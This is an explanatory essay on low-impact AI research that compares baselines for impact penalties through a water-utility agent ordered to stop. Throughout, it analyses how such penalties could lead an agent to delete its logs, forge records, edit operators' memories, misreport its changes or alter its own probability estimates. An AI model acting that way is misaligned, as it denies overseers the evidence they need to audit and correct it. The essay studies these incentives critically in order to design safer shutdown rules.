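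Some researchers have proposed using undetectability to define low impact. In his blog post *Reduced impact AI* (2013), Armstrong suggests that a "Mr. Y" would have had little effect on the world if people came back in 50 years and couldn't find any evidence that he had existed. Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of an inhabitant of 19th-century London. If someone with all of today's evidence can't tell whether this person ever lived, the person probably had very little impact.

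This approach is attractive because anything big leaves evidence, so the designer doesn't need to list everything that matters. *Reduced impact in practice* (Armstrong, 2014) gives the example of an AI that fills the universe with paperclips, which would leave paperclips everywhere, planets short of iron, and light carrying images of its factories.

An AI might hide this evidence from people or leave nobody alive to look for it, so Armstrong's examiner is imaginary. It is a version of the AI with almost unlimited time and memory that studies a slice of the world 50 years later. The real AI has to estimate what this examiner would conclude.

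Let X be the event that the start signal gets through and the AI comes on, and ¬X the event that the signal fails. If the examiner has data g and background knowledge b, the strength of the evidence is the likelihood ratio

P(g | X, b) / P(g | ¬X, b).

The ratio is 1 when the data are equally likely whether or not the AI came on, and 2 when they are twice as likely if it did. The 2013 post uses the AI's own estimate of this ratio as the penalty. An AI with no other goal would choose whichever action made it hardest for the examiner to tell that it had ever been on.

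Armstrong calls this a complicated way of making the AI do nothing. That might be a good description of shutdown for an AI that has only just been switched on, but an agent that has been working for days has already left traces, and doing nothing would leave them all in place.

The definition also misses things that matter a great deal but leave no evidence, even without clever concealment. Armstrong mentions that such an AI could make people's deaths more pleasant in ways nobody could detect later. By the same reasoning, it could make them worse.

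### Adding up the traces

Likelihood ratios from independent traces multiply. Suppose the water agent has left four traces: an odd valve setting, an unfamiliar clamp, a small dip in Monday's water pressure and a scribbled note on an operator's desk. Each would be half as likely if the agent had not run, so each has a likelihood ratio of 2. Together they give a ratio of 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 16. If the agent removes the note, the ratio falls to 8.

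A log is much stronger evidence than a scribbled note. A file listing the agent's commands under its own name might be a million times as likely to exist if the agent ran than if it didn't. Combined with the four weak traces, it gives a likelihood ratio of 16 million. Removing all four weak traces would reduce the ratio only to a million, while removing the file alone would reduce it to 16, so the agent gains most by destroying the strongest evidence.

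Armstrong and Levinstein noticed that an examiner with all the data in the slice might detect any AI, however small the AI's effects, so they ask how much data the examiner needs. The examiner receives a random sample containing a share ρ of all the data, and R is the smallest share at which the expected ratio exceeds 10. A ratio of 10 in favour of the AI never having come on also counts. They describe the choice of 10 as somewhat arbitrary.

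For a simple version, suppose the examiner finds each trace with probability ρ and learns nothing from the ones it misses. A trace then multiplies the ratio by 2 with probability ρ and by 1 otherwise, which averages 1 + ρ. With n traces, the expected ratio is (1 + ρ)ⁿ, and it reaches 10 when

ρ = 10^(1/n) − 1.

| Traces left behind | Ratio with all the data | Share of the data needed to reach 10 |
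|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 12% |
| 8 | 256 | 33% |
| 4 | 16 | 78% |
| 3 | 8 | Never reaches 10 |

### The sign in the printed formula

As printed, the paper's formula mistakenly rewards an AI for leaving more traces. Armstrong and Levinstein's AI maximises U = u − μR, so a larger R lowers its score, but the R they define here gets larger as the traces get fewer. It is 0.12 with 20 traces and 0.78 with four. If μ is 1, an agent with four traces could raise its score by 0.66 by leaving 16 more.

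The surrounding text shows that the opposite was intended, because it says that an AI that optimises the world will leave many traces and one that changes little will leave few. The penalty therefore has to fall as the required share rises. One way to do this is to subtract 1/ρ instead of ρ, which makes the penalty 8.2 for 20 traces, 1.3 for four, and zero if no amount of data would reveal the agent.

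The blog posts don't have this problem. The 2013 version penalises the ratio itself, which rises with every trace. The 2014 version, which Armstrong developed with Yudkowsky, treats a need for more data as a sign of less impact.

With the sign corrected, an agent lowers its penalty from 1.3 to zero by going from four traces to three. The formula now penalises large impacts, as intended, but it also gives the agent an incentive to remove the note on the operator's desk.

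The 2014 version sets a less strict standard than invisibility. It compares two computers in similarly shielded rooms. One computes digits of *e*, and somebody deletes its program soon afterwards. The other runs an AI that wants paperclips. The AI's impact is low enough if the examiner would need as much data to reach a ratio of 90 to 1 about the AI as about the digit program. Even the digit program gives off some radiation, so the AI can leave a little evidence.

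Armstrong points out that the AI could exploit a loophole by taking over the universe, finding out whether the digit program had run, and writing the answer everywhere. Both computers would then be equally easy to detect. He suggests counting only evidence of the digit program that isn't also evidence of the AI, and says the point needs more thought.

### A box to hide the AI from people

Designers usually put an AI in a sealed environment, or box, to stop it from affecting the outside world. Armstrong and Levinstein want a box for another reason, to keep people from seeing that the AI is active. Any visible difference between the world where the AI is on and the world where it is off then comes from the AI's decisions rather than from its merely being on.

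In the 2013 post, the box is a private room where the AI can move around and use whatever tools it likes. After an hour, somebody overwrites its mind and gives the room "a vigorous shake". This setup gives the AI "the option of pretending it never existed". If reporters had watched the launch, the AI could not easily make the world look as though the launch had failed.

Confining the AI to a box reduces its incentive to erase evidence that it existed, because there are fewer traces to erase. For example, if nobody saw the AI turn on, it has no witnesses to act against.

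But a useful AI has to send a message out of the box, and Armstrong and Levinstein admit that a coherent message is itself very strong evidence that the AI came on. In their setup, a source of random text supplies the message if the AI is off. Suppose the message has 20 characters, each a letter or a space. Random typing would produce any particular message about once in 4 × 10²⁸ attempts. If the AI was certain to send that message, the likelihood ratio is about 4 × 10²⁸ in favor of the AI having been on, and a scribbled note hardly matters by comparison.

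The consequences could also spread well beyond the message. People might report and discuss that the AI had acted at all, and the news could influence AI development, economic policy or philosophy. Armstrong and Levinstein conclude that there may be no safe value of μ, because the AI must either do nothing or have a large impact.

They suggest putting something else in the box that could have written the message, such as a person or a simpler chatbot. If the chatbot would have sent the same answer half the time, the ratio falls to 2. The trouble is that the AI then does best by imitating the chatbot perfectly, in which case the designers might as well have used the chatbot. (Armstrong and Levinstein's way round this is to compare only worlds in which people later announce that the advice was good.)

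None of this would help the water agent much, because its operators talk to it every day and it opens valves that anybody can see.

### From files to memories

The same argument applies to people's memories. If the operators in the baseline world don't know about the repair, their knowledge of it in the actual world is a deviation, just like the log.

Arbital's *low impact* page gives the extreme case, an AI that edits people's brains so they don't notice the changes it makes. The page lists this among the dangers of growing capability. A weak AI can't edit brains, so its designers may test it for years and see only harmless ways of keeping its impact low, but a more capable AI with the same goal has more ways to offset its effects. The page also objects to the goal itself, arguing that even people who think an advanced AI should conceal its existence have little reason to want the events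 it causes to go unnoticed.

The agent may also have to fabricate evidence to match the baseline. In Armstrong and Levinstein's never-on world, the start signal gets lost on the wire, but the town has still bought the agent, and the operators remember pressing the start button and seeing nothing happen. Somebody has probably filed a fault report. If the agent wiped every record and memory of itself, the result would still differ from the never-on world. A close match would require a forged fault report and operators who falsely remember a failed launch.

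Lindner and colleagues note that later researchers changed this baseline slightly. Armstrong and Levinstein's agent was never deployed, while the later agent is present but takes no action, and its presence alone can influence the world. For the town's records, the difference is considerable:

| | Agent never came on | Agent on, but never acted | From-now baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| What operators remember of the launch | It failed | It worked | It worked |
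| Monday's log | None | A log with no commands | The log as the agent wrote it |
| What operators learn when they check on Thursday | No agent has run | The agent did nothing | The agent mended the pipe |

An agent with the middle baseline has a reason to hide what it did, which could mean falsifying its log, but no reason to hide that it exists. Naiff and Goel restate the undetectability measure in this form, as how much the evidence reveals about whether the agent took a particular action or did nothing.

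### Which traces the measure covers

All of this comes from formulas and thought experiments. Lindner and colleagues wrote in 2021 that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet turned the comparison of probabilities into a concrete method. In practice, the strength of the incentive would depend heavily on what the measure compares.

A designer could leave the agent's log files out of the measure, as Armstrong and Levinstein do with the AI's electricity use. Public knowledge is harder to leave out because it affects other things the measure needs to cover. News that an AI has been running a town's water supply might move a utility company's share price, and Armstrong and Levinstein's list includes the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If the designer drops share prices, the measure no longer detects an AI that crashes the market.

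A list of coarse features, such as air pressure and share prices, wouldn't register an unread log. Another of Armstrong and Levinstein's measures is based on how much knowing X changes the expected score under many different utility functions, excluding those that depend directly on X. It wouldn't register the log much either. The random-sampling measure does register it, because it draws on all the data in the slice.

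A designer can therefore avoid some of the problem by choosing a coarse measure, but this works only while the log has no consequences. If reading it would lead the town to cancel a contract or sue the manufacturer, coarse measures would count those effects too, so the agent has more reason to erase records that matter more to people.

The incentive should weaken as such agents become common. Armstrong's earlier post, *The mathematics of reduced impact*, treats the social effect of a successful run as mainly a problem for the first few AIs. If 200 towns already have water agents, the news that one more has run changes very little. But Monday's log still records what this agent did to the pipe.

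Leaving records out of the measure makes the agent indifferent to them, but doesn't make it preserve them. It might still delete the logs to free disk space, or because the town's reaction to them would change something the measure does cover.

### When erasure makes things worse

Erasing a record has effects of its own. Suppose a log counts as 0.05 of deviation and the agent deletes it. The operators notice the gap and close a pumping station for a week while they search for an intruder. If the closure counts as 0.3, deleting the log has increased the agent's deviation by 0.25.

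Deleting a trace can also raise the likelihood ratio, because an examiner who knows that the agent tends to erase things will be suspicious of gaps. If deleting one of the four traces leaves a gap that is three times as likely when the agent ran as when it didn't, the combined ratio rises from 16 to 2 × 2 × 2 × 3, or 24.

Erasing a record also doesn't undo what people did after reading it. A commenter on *The mathematics of reduced impact* imagines an AI that answers a question with the single word "YES". Reading the answer makes somebody sneeze, and the sneeze eventually prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. To offset this effect, the AI breaks out of its box and destroys Florida, imitating a hurricane as closely as it can.

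Earlier in the same comments, someone had objected that such an AI would use nanotechnology on a massive scale to keep the world as it would have been if the AI had never been turned on. The reply was that the AI can always choose to do nothing. If its task is worth at most 1 point, it won't accept a plan that brings a penalty of more than 1. This is a good answer for an AI that hasn't started. After a stop order, doing nothing no longer brings the penalty down to zero, because the agent has left traces that count toward the penalty until it removes them.

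A reader commenting on *Reduced impact AI* suggested an extreme case of concealment, in which an AI whose examiner looks only at a slice of time 50 years away runs amok for 49 years and spends the last year putting everything back. The reply was that the AI would have to recreate all the art and engineering of the missing years and fill the world with people who had false memories of that time. It would also have to catch the light that had already escaped into space. It could do this by surrounding the solar system with mirrors, but it would then have to hide the mirrors too.

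The reader replied with the example of a dust cloud that would hide the Earth from the rest of the universe in the meantime. Both sides liked the idea of examining a long period instead of a single moment. The outcome condition already does this because it applies at every time after the grace period.

Starting the comparison when the grace period ends protects against a 49-year rampage, but it strengthens the incentive to erase ordinary records. Armstrong chose a 50-year delay so that traces of what happened in the box would fade by themselves. Under the outcome condition, the comparison might begin on Wednesday evening, when every log is still on disk and every operator still remembers the repair, so the agent can't wait for those traces to fade.

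The mirrors show how hard it is to cover up something large, but something small is much easier to cover up, and a tolerance increases the difference. The whole town knows about the water agent, so deleting one file wouldn't bring its deviation anywhere near a tight tolerance. An agent that ran for an hour at night and left four faint traces might get within the tolerance by removing one. Erasure therefore works best for the runs that people know least about, which are also the runs where they would learn the most from a surviving log.

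### Records under the from-now baseline

The from-now baseline reverses the incentive. If the agent does nothing more from Wednesday on, Monday's log stays on disk and the operators read it on Thursday. Deleting the log would keep them from learning what it contains, which would move the actual world away from the baseline. As long as the measure covers what the operators know, or what they do as a result, the agent has a reason not to erase the log or the operators' memories.

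This protects only the records that would have survived anyway. If the system overwrites old logs every Friday, the baseline includes the loss of Monday's log, so saving a copy counts as a deviation. Telling the operators about the clamp is also a deviation if they weren't going to ask about it. The agent has a reason not to hide anything new, but no reason to volunteer information or restore a log that it deleted on Tuesday.

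### The conflict with auditing

People investigating an agent usually want evidence of what it did. The abort function described on Arbital has to preserve the AI's log files when it suspends the AI to disk. If every nanomachine quietly destroys itself, as in the ending Yudkowsky describes, those files may be the best evidence of what the machines did. Taylor et al. (2016) want an AI to avoid large side effects but also to notify people of any large impacts its goal might have, so they want it to leave at least that trace.

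Taylor et al. also discuss a proposal to train a system to produce a report alongside each action, to help a human judge the action. For example, a system that writes a story could list the works it borrowed from. The report should be informative even when that lowers the system's score, but under an undetectability measure, an informative report raises the penalty.

Erasing the records also undermines the outcome-based test. Nobody can observe the world in which the agent never ran, so an engineer has to use the records to work out what the agent changed. Without Monday's log, she may assume that the pipe was sound all along and find no deviation.

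The strength of this incentive depends on who calculates the penalty. Suppose the mended pipe counts as 0.4 of deviation and the log as 0.05. If the agent calculates the penalty accurately, deleting the log reduces it by only 0.05, because the pipe still counts. If the engineers calculate the penalty from whatever records they can find, deleting the log could remove the full 0.45, even if the agent leaves the pipe mended. Taking the calculation away from the agent as a safeguard could therefore make erasing the log nine times as valuable to it.

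Leaving the calculation with the AI creates a different risk. Armstrong and Levinstein ask what would happen if an AI altered the part of itself that estimates probabilities. They reason that an AI committed to low impact ought to make sure its later versions are committed too, but they don't find this argument fully reassuring. Naiff and Goel warn that an agent has a reason to change its model of the world until it believes that its impact is low. The agent would then also have a reason to erase its own memory, because it won't count the mended pipe as a deviation if it no longer knows about the repair.

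An agent that expects to be scored this way can also act before the stop order. Armstrong describes an AI in a room with a constant stream of paperclips passing through it. The AI could add a few without anyone noticing, especially if people had been sloppy about counting. A few extra paperclips do no harm, but an agent with the same goal would have a reason, from its first day, to prefer work that nobody measures, and a chemical store with no inventory over one that keeps careful records.

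The town could protect itself by copying the logs to a machine that the agent can't alter. That would preserve the evidence, but the copy would still be a difference from the never-on world. If the measure covers the copy and the tolerance is tight enough, the agent can never count as stopped, even if it has followed every instruction.

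## Rules that limit what must be undone

The fixed baseline causes the problems with the mended pipe and the logs. Researchers have proposed several ways to replace or soften it, all of which let some past effects stand. The town needs a rule under which the agent leaves Monday's repair and the logs alone but still deals sensibly with a dosing programme that has six days left.

### Comparing each action with doing nothing

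The stepwise baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action, and it is reset at every step. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* explains that the agent is therefore penalized for each change only once, at the same time as it receives any reward for it. An agent that lifts a vase off a conveyor belt is penalized for doing so. One step later, the baseline already includes the safe vase, so putting it back on the belt would be a new change with a new penalty.

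After a stop order, an agent scored only by this penalty halts, because doing nothing scores zero and no action scores higher. It leaves the pipe mended and the logs on disk.

In its simplest form, the comparison misses slow effects. Vika's example is an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building. A moment later the vase is still whole, and by the time it hits the ground, it would break even if the agent did nothing more. Loading a timetable into the pumps on Tuesday is similar, since the water barely changes in the first minute.

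The usual fix is an inaction rollout. The agent forecasts how the world will develop if it does nothing further, once from the state its action produced and once from the baseline state, and is penalised for the difference between the forecasts. Turner and colleagues compare the two at a single future time. The DeepMind paper instead averages over all future times, giving the state k steps ahead a weight of (1 − γ)γᵏ. The choice matters for the dosing programme because any brown water would not reach the taps until next week. A comparison three days ahead would miss it. The average would include it, and with γ = 0.9 per day, a day one week ahead still has 48% of today's weight.

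A penalty based on forecasts covers slow harm, but it gives the agent no reason to prevent that harm once the penalty has been applied. The open door example has this problem, and it is worse in Vika's other example.

An agent is rewarded for driving a car along a straight road from A to B, and receives the reward on arrival. Once the car has accelerated, it rolls at constant speed unless the agent intervenes. On the way, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. When the agent accelerates, its forecast shows the car running the light and hitting the pedestrian, so the agent receives the penalty for the collision immediately, whether or not it later brakes. Once the car is moving, the collision is the default outcome, so driving on adds no penalty.

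To put illustrative numbers on this, let arrival be worth 15 points, the collision carry a penalty of 10, and braking lose half a point in delay:

| | Drives on | Brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise baseline, losses only | 15 − 10 = 5 | 15 − 10 − 0.5 = 4.5 |
| Stepwise baseline, all differences | 5 | 4.5 − 10 = −5.5 |
| Fixed baseline | 5, and less for every further step | 14.5 |

In the middle row, the agent pays a second time for braking, because a living pedestrian now departs from the default. Under the fixed baseline, the comparison is with a car still parked at A, so braking is clearly best. (The table ignores any penalty for having moved the car.)

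If arriving at B were worth 8 points instead of 15, the stepwise agent would never set off, even though it could drive there without hurting anyone. As Lindner and colleagues point out, this happens because the forecast assumes that the agent does nothing after its current action, which leaves out the later actions that would keep the drive safe. They suggest forecasting with the agent's current policy instead. That might get the car moving, but the forecast would then depend on the policy that the penalty is supposed to shape.

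Researchers use this baseline despite these faults. Tong, Lu and colleagues adopted it in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) because a fixed baseline can keep penalizing the agent for a single action, and because an agent that does nothing should receive no penalty. Their gridworld is based on a Chinese story about a boy who smashes a water vat to save a child inside.

The baseline also leaves out harm that would have happened without the agent. In one of the researchers' layouts, the vat with a person in it stood on the agent's shortest route. With only the task reward, the agent smashed the vat to get past, and so freed the person, in 98.7% of episodes. Adding the penalty for side effects reduced the rate to 0.3%. Leaving the person in the vat incurred no penalty, because they would have stayed there anyway. Adding a separate reward for effects on other people raised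 the rate to 99.8%.

### An agent that ties its own hands

In a comment on Vika's post, Stuart Armstrong objected that the stepwise penalty is time-inconsistent. An agent is time-inconsistent (or dynamically inconsistent) if it would give up some reward now to restrict what it can do later. Other people could exploit such an agent.

A maintenance robot at the pumping station has a deviation measure based on attainable utility with one extra task, pulling a lever that opens a sluice. The task is worth 1 point, discounted by 10% per step, so it is worth 0.9ⁿ when the robot is n steps away. The robot does not plan to pull the lever, but its rounds take it from eight steps away to three and back, and each step makes the lever easier or harder to reach than standing still would.

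- Walking in changes the value of the lever task from 0.43 to 0.73, a total penalty of about 0.30.
- Walking out changes it back, for another 0.30.
- If the robot padlocks the lever and throws away the key before it starts, the value falls from 0.43 to zero. The robot pays 0.43 once and nothing on any later round.

The padlock is worth using after just one round, because the measure depends on what the robot could have done. The padlock changes that without changing what the robot was going to do.

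A fixed baseline can create an incentive similar to the stepwise baseline's if the measure depends on the agent's own options. A measure based only on the town's water would give the robot no reason to buy a padlock, but researchers usually combine the stepwise baseline with options-based measures. This is dangerous for shutdown because the robot may lock itself out of something it will need. If ending the dosing safely on Wednesday requires opening the sluice, nobody will be able to open it in time.

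### Counting from the stop order

The from-now baseline branches off once, when the stop order arrives. For an agent that halts immediately, it gives the same result as the stepwise baseline. The two differ when the agent acts during its grace period.

Suppose the water agent closes a valve by mistake an hour after the order. Under the from-now baseline, the closed valve counts as a deviation until the agent reopens it, whereas under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized once and the closed valve then counts as normal.

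The stepwise baseline also suits the outcome condition poorly, because that condition needs a tolerance and small changes within it can add up. With ε = 0.5, an agent could shift the chemistry of the town's water by 0.1 every hour and pass each check, even though the total shift would reach 2.4 in a day. With the from-now baseline, the agent would fail the check within six hours.

Another advantage Naiff and Goel point to is that the from-now baseline requires only a forecast from a state people can observe, while a fixed baseline requires the agent to reconstruct a past that never happened. The engineers could record the valves, pressures and files when the order is given and forecast from that record. Under the from-now baseline, the agent also has no reason to delete logs that would otherwise survive.

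The price, as with the self-driving car in the curve, is that any harm already on its way counts as normal.

A designer could respond by changing what happens when the agent does nothing. Suppose the pump controllers taper off the doses by themselves whenever they lose contact with the agent for an hour. The do-nothing baseline then includes a safe ending, so an agent that halts matches it and the town's doses still taper off. This builds an abort plan into the equipment, but it works only for effects that somebody foresaw.

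In the discussion under Krakovna's post, Turner similarly suggested training a "dumber" policy to stand in for inaction. For a car, the stand-in might stay in its lane and brake at red lights, so the comparison would reflect what normally happens on a road instead of what happens when nobody is steering. But somebody has to decide what the stand-in should learn. When another commenter asked whether the baseline itself could be good or bad, Krakovna replied that it only describes what happens by default and is used to filter out effects the agent didn't cause. Specifying what *should* happen usually takes human input for each environment.

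Backup systems make inaction even harder to define. Arbital's *low impact* page describes two AIs that share a task, each ready to do all of it if the other fails. Each can reason that the outcome would be about the same without it, so each counts its own impact as almost nothing, however much the pair does. If the town has an identical spare water agent that takes over when the first one halts, the from-now baseline includes everything the spare will do, so the first agent counts as stopped even though the spare keeps running the pumps.

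### Restarting the comparison at each reward

Vika's reset, which restarts the fixed baseline at each task reward, can be put exactly. If the last reward came at time k, then

bₜ = the state at time k, followed by t − k steps of doing nothing.

In a comment, Krakovna stressed the second half of this definition. If the baseline were simply the state at time k, the agent would have the same reason to interfere as it had in the sushi example.

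In the town example, the reset gives nearly the right result. The baseline includes Monday's repair. It doesn't include any dosing, because the agent loaded the dosing timetable on Tuesday and has earned nothing for it yet. After the stop order, the agent therefore has a reason to cancel the dosing programme but no reason to reopen the leak. The reset doesn't settle whether cancelling halfway is wise. The baseline also includes Monday's log but not Tuesday's.

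All of this depends on when the reward arrives. If the town had also rewarded the agent for loading the timetable, the remaining doses would be part of the baseline, and the agent would leave them running. The method also assumes that the designer hasn't added shaping rewards, which are small rewards for partial progress that help an agent learn faster. If an agent were rewarded for digging down to the pipe, its baseline would reset to include the hole in the road, and it would have no reason to fill the hole if it were then ordered to stop.

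A subtler weakness involves the two valves the agent shut to work on the pipe. If the reward arrives as soon as the clamp holds, the valves are still closed, and their closed state becomes part of the new baseline.

Because of the forecast at each restart, the agent is penalized for the homes that would lose water if the valves stayed closed. If it can delay collecting its reward, it will reopen the valves first to avoid the penalty. If the reward arrives automatically, it incurs the penalty and then has no further reason to fix anything. A designer could avoid this by rewarding the agent for water running at the taps instead of for a tight clamp.

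### A limited window

Naiff and Goel sketch a compromise based on time. At time t, the agent chooses a whole plan for the next τ steps and compares the result with doing nothing for those steps, so the baseline stays fixed for τ steps. Within this window, the agent has a reason to undo what it did, so it closes the door on its way to the shop. After the window, it treats its earlier effects as part of the background and does not undo them.

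Limiting what must be undone is attractive because it protects old changes, such as a repair that has led 40 homes to get rid of their tanks, from reversal.

But a window sorts effects only by age. The window has to open after Monday's repair and before Tuesday's programme to leave the repair in place and cancel the dosing. If the agent had done the two jobs in the opposite order, no window would work, because any window long enough to cover the dosing would also cover the repair.

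A time window doesn't cover harm that arrives after it closes. If a three-day window opens on Tuesday, it doesn't include next week's brown water. An agent choosing between a chemical that causes a little trouble tomorrow and one that causes a lot of trouble in ten days would therefore have a reason to pick the second. A ten-day window would cover that later harm, but any stop order could then reverse ten days of useful work.

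### Exempting a message or an announced result

Armstrong and Levinstein keep the comparison with a world in which the AI never came on, but compare only worlds that share a chosen fact. In the simplest version the fact is the AI's own message, O. The penalty becomes

R = max |P(V | X, O) − P(V | ¬X, O)|.

V is one possible combination of values for all the coarse features, the maximum is taken over every such combination, and X is again the event that the AI comes on. In the second term, the source of random text happens to produce the same message. People read the same words in both kinds of world, so the effects of reading them appear in both terms and cancel. If the AI also takes over a factory, that effect appears in only one term, and the AI is penalized for it.

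This protects people from everything the AI does except send the message. Armstrong and Levinstein call the message an "unsafe output channel" because it can be very dangerous and the formula doesn't restrict its contents.

They therefore suggest choosing a fact about results. Suppose the AI gives stock market advice, and its users will announce that the advice was good if they have multiplied their fortune by ten after a year. This announcement, A, replaces O in the formula. The AI now compares a world where it gave advice and the users got rich with a world where a random message made them rich by luck. Becoming rich and its ordinary consequences are therefore exempt.

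The comparison is safest if the lucky world isn't too strange. In one version there are 1,000 stocks, the AI recommends one, and a random choice replaces it if the AI is off. A is the announcement that the chosen stock beat all the others, so

P(A | ¬X) = 1/1000.

The AI might raise that probability to, say, 60% without any penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein describe this as a "probability pump", which makes a possible outcome more likely without making the world unusual in other ways. They warn that it would be very dangerous to give the AI the goal of causing the announcement, because people can announce success without having succeeded. The comparison world has no AI that could exploit this.

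Something similar could work for the mended pipe. Let A be an announcement by the town's engineers on Wednesday that the main is sound. Without the agent, they would announce this only if somebody else had found the leak early. In that world, the homes have water, a repair crew has reopened its valves, and nobody is dosing the pipes. The agent would then have a reason to leave the pipe mended, reopen its own valves and cancel the dosing. This is close to what people want, which is for the agent to keep the intended result and undo the side effects.

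The formula has three problems. First, it doesn't exempt logs. The lucky comparison world contains a repair crew's paperwork instead of the agent's records, so the agent has a reason to forge a work order. Second, the comparison world includes whatever usually accompanies the luck. If the town finds leaks early mainly in weeks when it sends out a full inspection team, which usually finds two others, the comparison world has three mended leaks and the agent has a reason to look for the other two. Third, and most seriously, the penalty covers only worlds in which the announcement takes place. If the agent botches the repair and floods a street, there is no announcement, so the penalty doesn't count the flood. A designer would need a separate penalty for failures.

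Armstrong and Levinstein also describe a version in which two AIs aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. One calculates the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical. Each minimises its impact only in worlds where the other is off. In those worlds the laser misses whatever coordinate the AI gives, so giving the right one counts as low impact. This fails if the AIs can observe their surroundings, because each would notice that the other is on, and its behaviour would become undefined. An agent that opens valves all over town would notice this within minutes.

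### Letting operators decide

The remaining option is to let people decide what must be undone. Operators can approve some consequences in advance, or the agent can halt, list the largest differences it has made and wait for someone to decide which to reverse. Lindner and colleagues suggest using the impact penalty similarly during a task, so that a high penalty would prompt the agent to seek feedback instead of just lowering its score.

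The difficulty is choosing what to ask about. Krakovna and colleagues mention a 2018 method in which the designer says which features of the world the agent may change, and the agent works out which others to ask about. The method needs a ready-made list of features, which means more work for the designer. Naiff and Goel suggest training a separate model on people's ratings of how large different impacts are, but warn that an agent might learn to exploit the model's mistakes.

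On Wednesday, the water agent might find 500 differences between the town and its fixed baseline. If the engineers have time for ten questions, they will see only the differences ranked highest. The mended pipe and the dosing should both be near the top. A closed valve that serves one empty house would be far down the list, and leaving it out would be a serious mistake if the house were about to become a clinic. The engineers also depend on the agent to report the differences honestly, and the agent may have a reason not to if their answers affect its score.

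The engineers also need a default, because the pumps keep dosing while the engineers decide. For most effects, the sensible default is to leave things as they are until somebody answers, but the dosing programme might need an abort plan that starts after, say, two hours unless an engineer objects.

Asking could also provide a baseline. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a 2021 proposal by Kosoy for agents that can hand any decision to a human. It compares an agent's performance with that of an agent that always hands over. The proposal is about performance rather than cleanup, but for shutdown, the baseline would be a town where the engineers had taken over at the moment of the stop order. They would presumably keep the pipe and the logs and do something sensible about the pumps, but predicting what they would do may be harder than asking them.

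### Why the agent needs to know the purpose

The rules that come closest to leaving the repair in place while dealing with its by-products all use some information about the task's purpose. The reset uses the timing of a reward, Armstrong and Levinstein's formula uses an announcement of success, and operators use their own knowledge. The form of the penalty suggests that this is not a coincidence, though that is an inference and not a published result.

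Let the penalty depend only on the current state s and the baseline state b, and consider two tasks in the same house:

1. The agent has to go to the shop, and opens the front door to get out.
2. The agent has to air the house, and opens the front door to let the wind in.

In both cases the door is open in s and closed in b, and everything else can be identical. The penalty d(s, b) is then the same, and closing the door reduces it by the same amount. After a stop order, no task reward distinguishes the cases, so the agent either closes the door in both or leaves it open in both, even though people want it closed in the first case and open in the second.

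A better deviation measure doesn't help, because any function gives the same answer for the same inputs. A better account of which effects are large doesn't help either. In the discussion of the red light, Armstrong argued that an impact measure must encode that a dead pedestrian is bad and a startled pigeon is fine. Krakovna answered that the agent should have a reason to undo either effect, and that the measure only has to rate the pedestrian's death as the larger one. That answer works for accidents but not for the mended pipe, which is both the largest change in the town and the one people most want to keep.

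The two houses can't be identical, since someone gave the agent different instructions in each. If a written order lies on the kitchen table, it is part of s, and a measure could take it into account. This limits the argument, because the information about purpose could be in the state, the baseline, the penalty or the operator's head, as long as the rule can use it and it survives the stop order.

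Under the stepwise and from-now baselines, the agent never has to undo earlier work, so the question doesn't arise. This is the right result for the second house but the wrong one for the first.

In 2021, Lindner and colleagues described a "crucial need" for a baseline that would allow wanted offsetting and prevent unwanted offsetting. No proposal from 2025 or 2026 appears to have supplied one. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, from November 2026, still describes the standard approach as penalising departures from a baseline in which the agent often does nothing.

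*Focused Skill Discovery* (Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen, 2025) is the closest recent work, though it addresses a different problem. It trains agents to learn skills that each change only certain named variables, such as the position of a tool. It defines a skill's side effects as the expected number of other variables that differ between the skill's start and end. In the experiments, the skills avoided side effects in later tasks without any change to the agent's goal.

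For the water agent, a skill with the pipe as its target could leave the pipe mended but would have to end with the valves open again. That is the right division, and it comes from a person naming the target. But the exemption doesn't cover the repair's consequences, so the improved water supply to 300 homes would count as a side effect unless the designer named that too. The rule also makes its comparison with the starting state, which can lead an agent to interfere with changes it didn't cause.

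### The rules applied to the town

The table shows the result of each rule when the stop order arrives on Wednesday. It assumes that the agent earned its only reward on Monday, when the pipe held, and that the measure covers the pipe, the dosing chemical and the records, with a tight tolerance.

| Rule | Mended pipe | Dosing, six days left | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline, for comparison | Reopen the leak | Cancel | Remove |
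| Stepwise baseline with forecasts | Leave mended | Leave running | Keep |
| From-now baseline | Leave mended | Leave running, unless the pumps taper by themselves | Keep |
| Restart at each reward | Leave mended | Cancel | Keep Monday's, remove later ones |
| Limited window | Leave mended only if the window opened after the repair | Cancel if the window opened before the programme | Remove those written since the window opened |
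| Comparison given the engineers' announcement | Leave mended | Cancel | Replace with a repair crew's paperwork |
| Operators decide | Leave mended, if they are asked | Finish or taper, as they judge safer | Keep |
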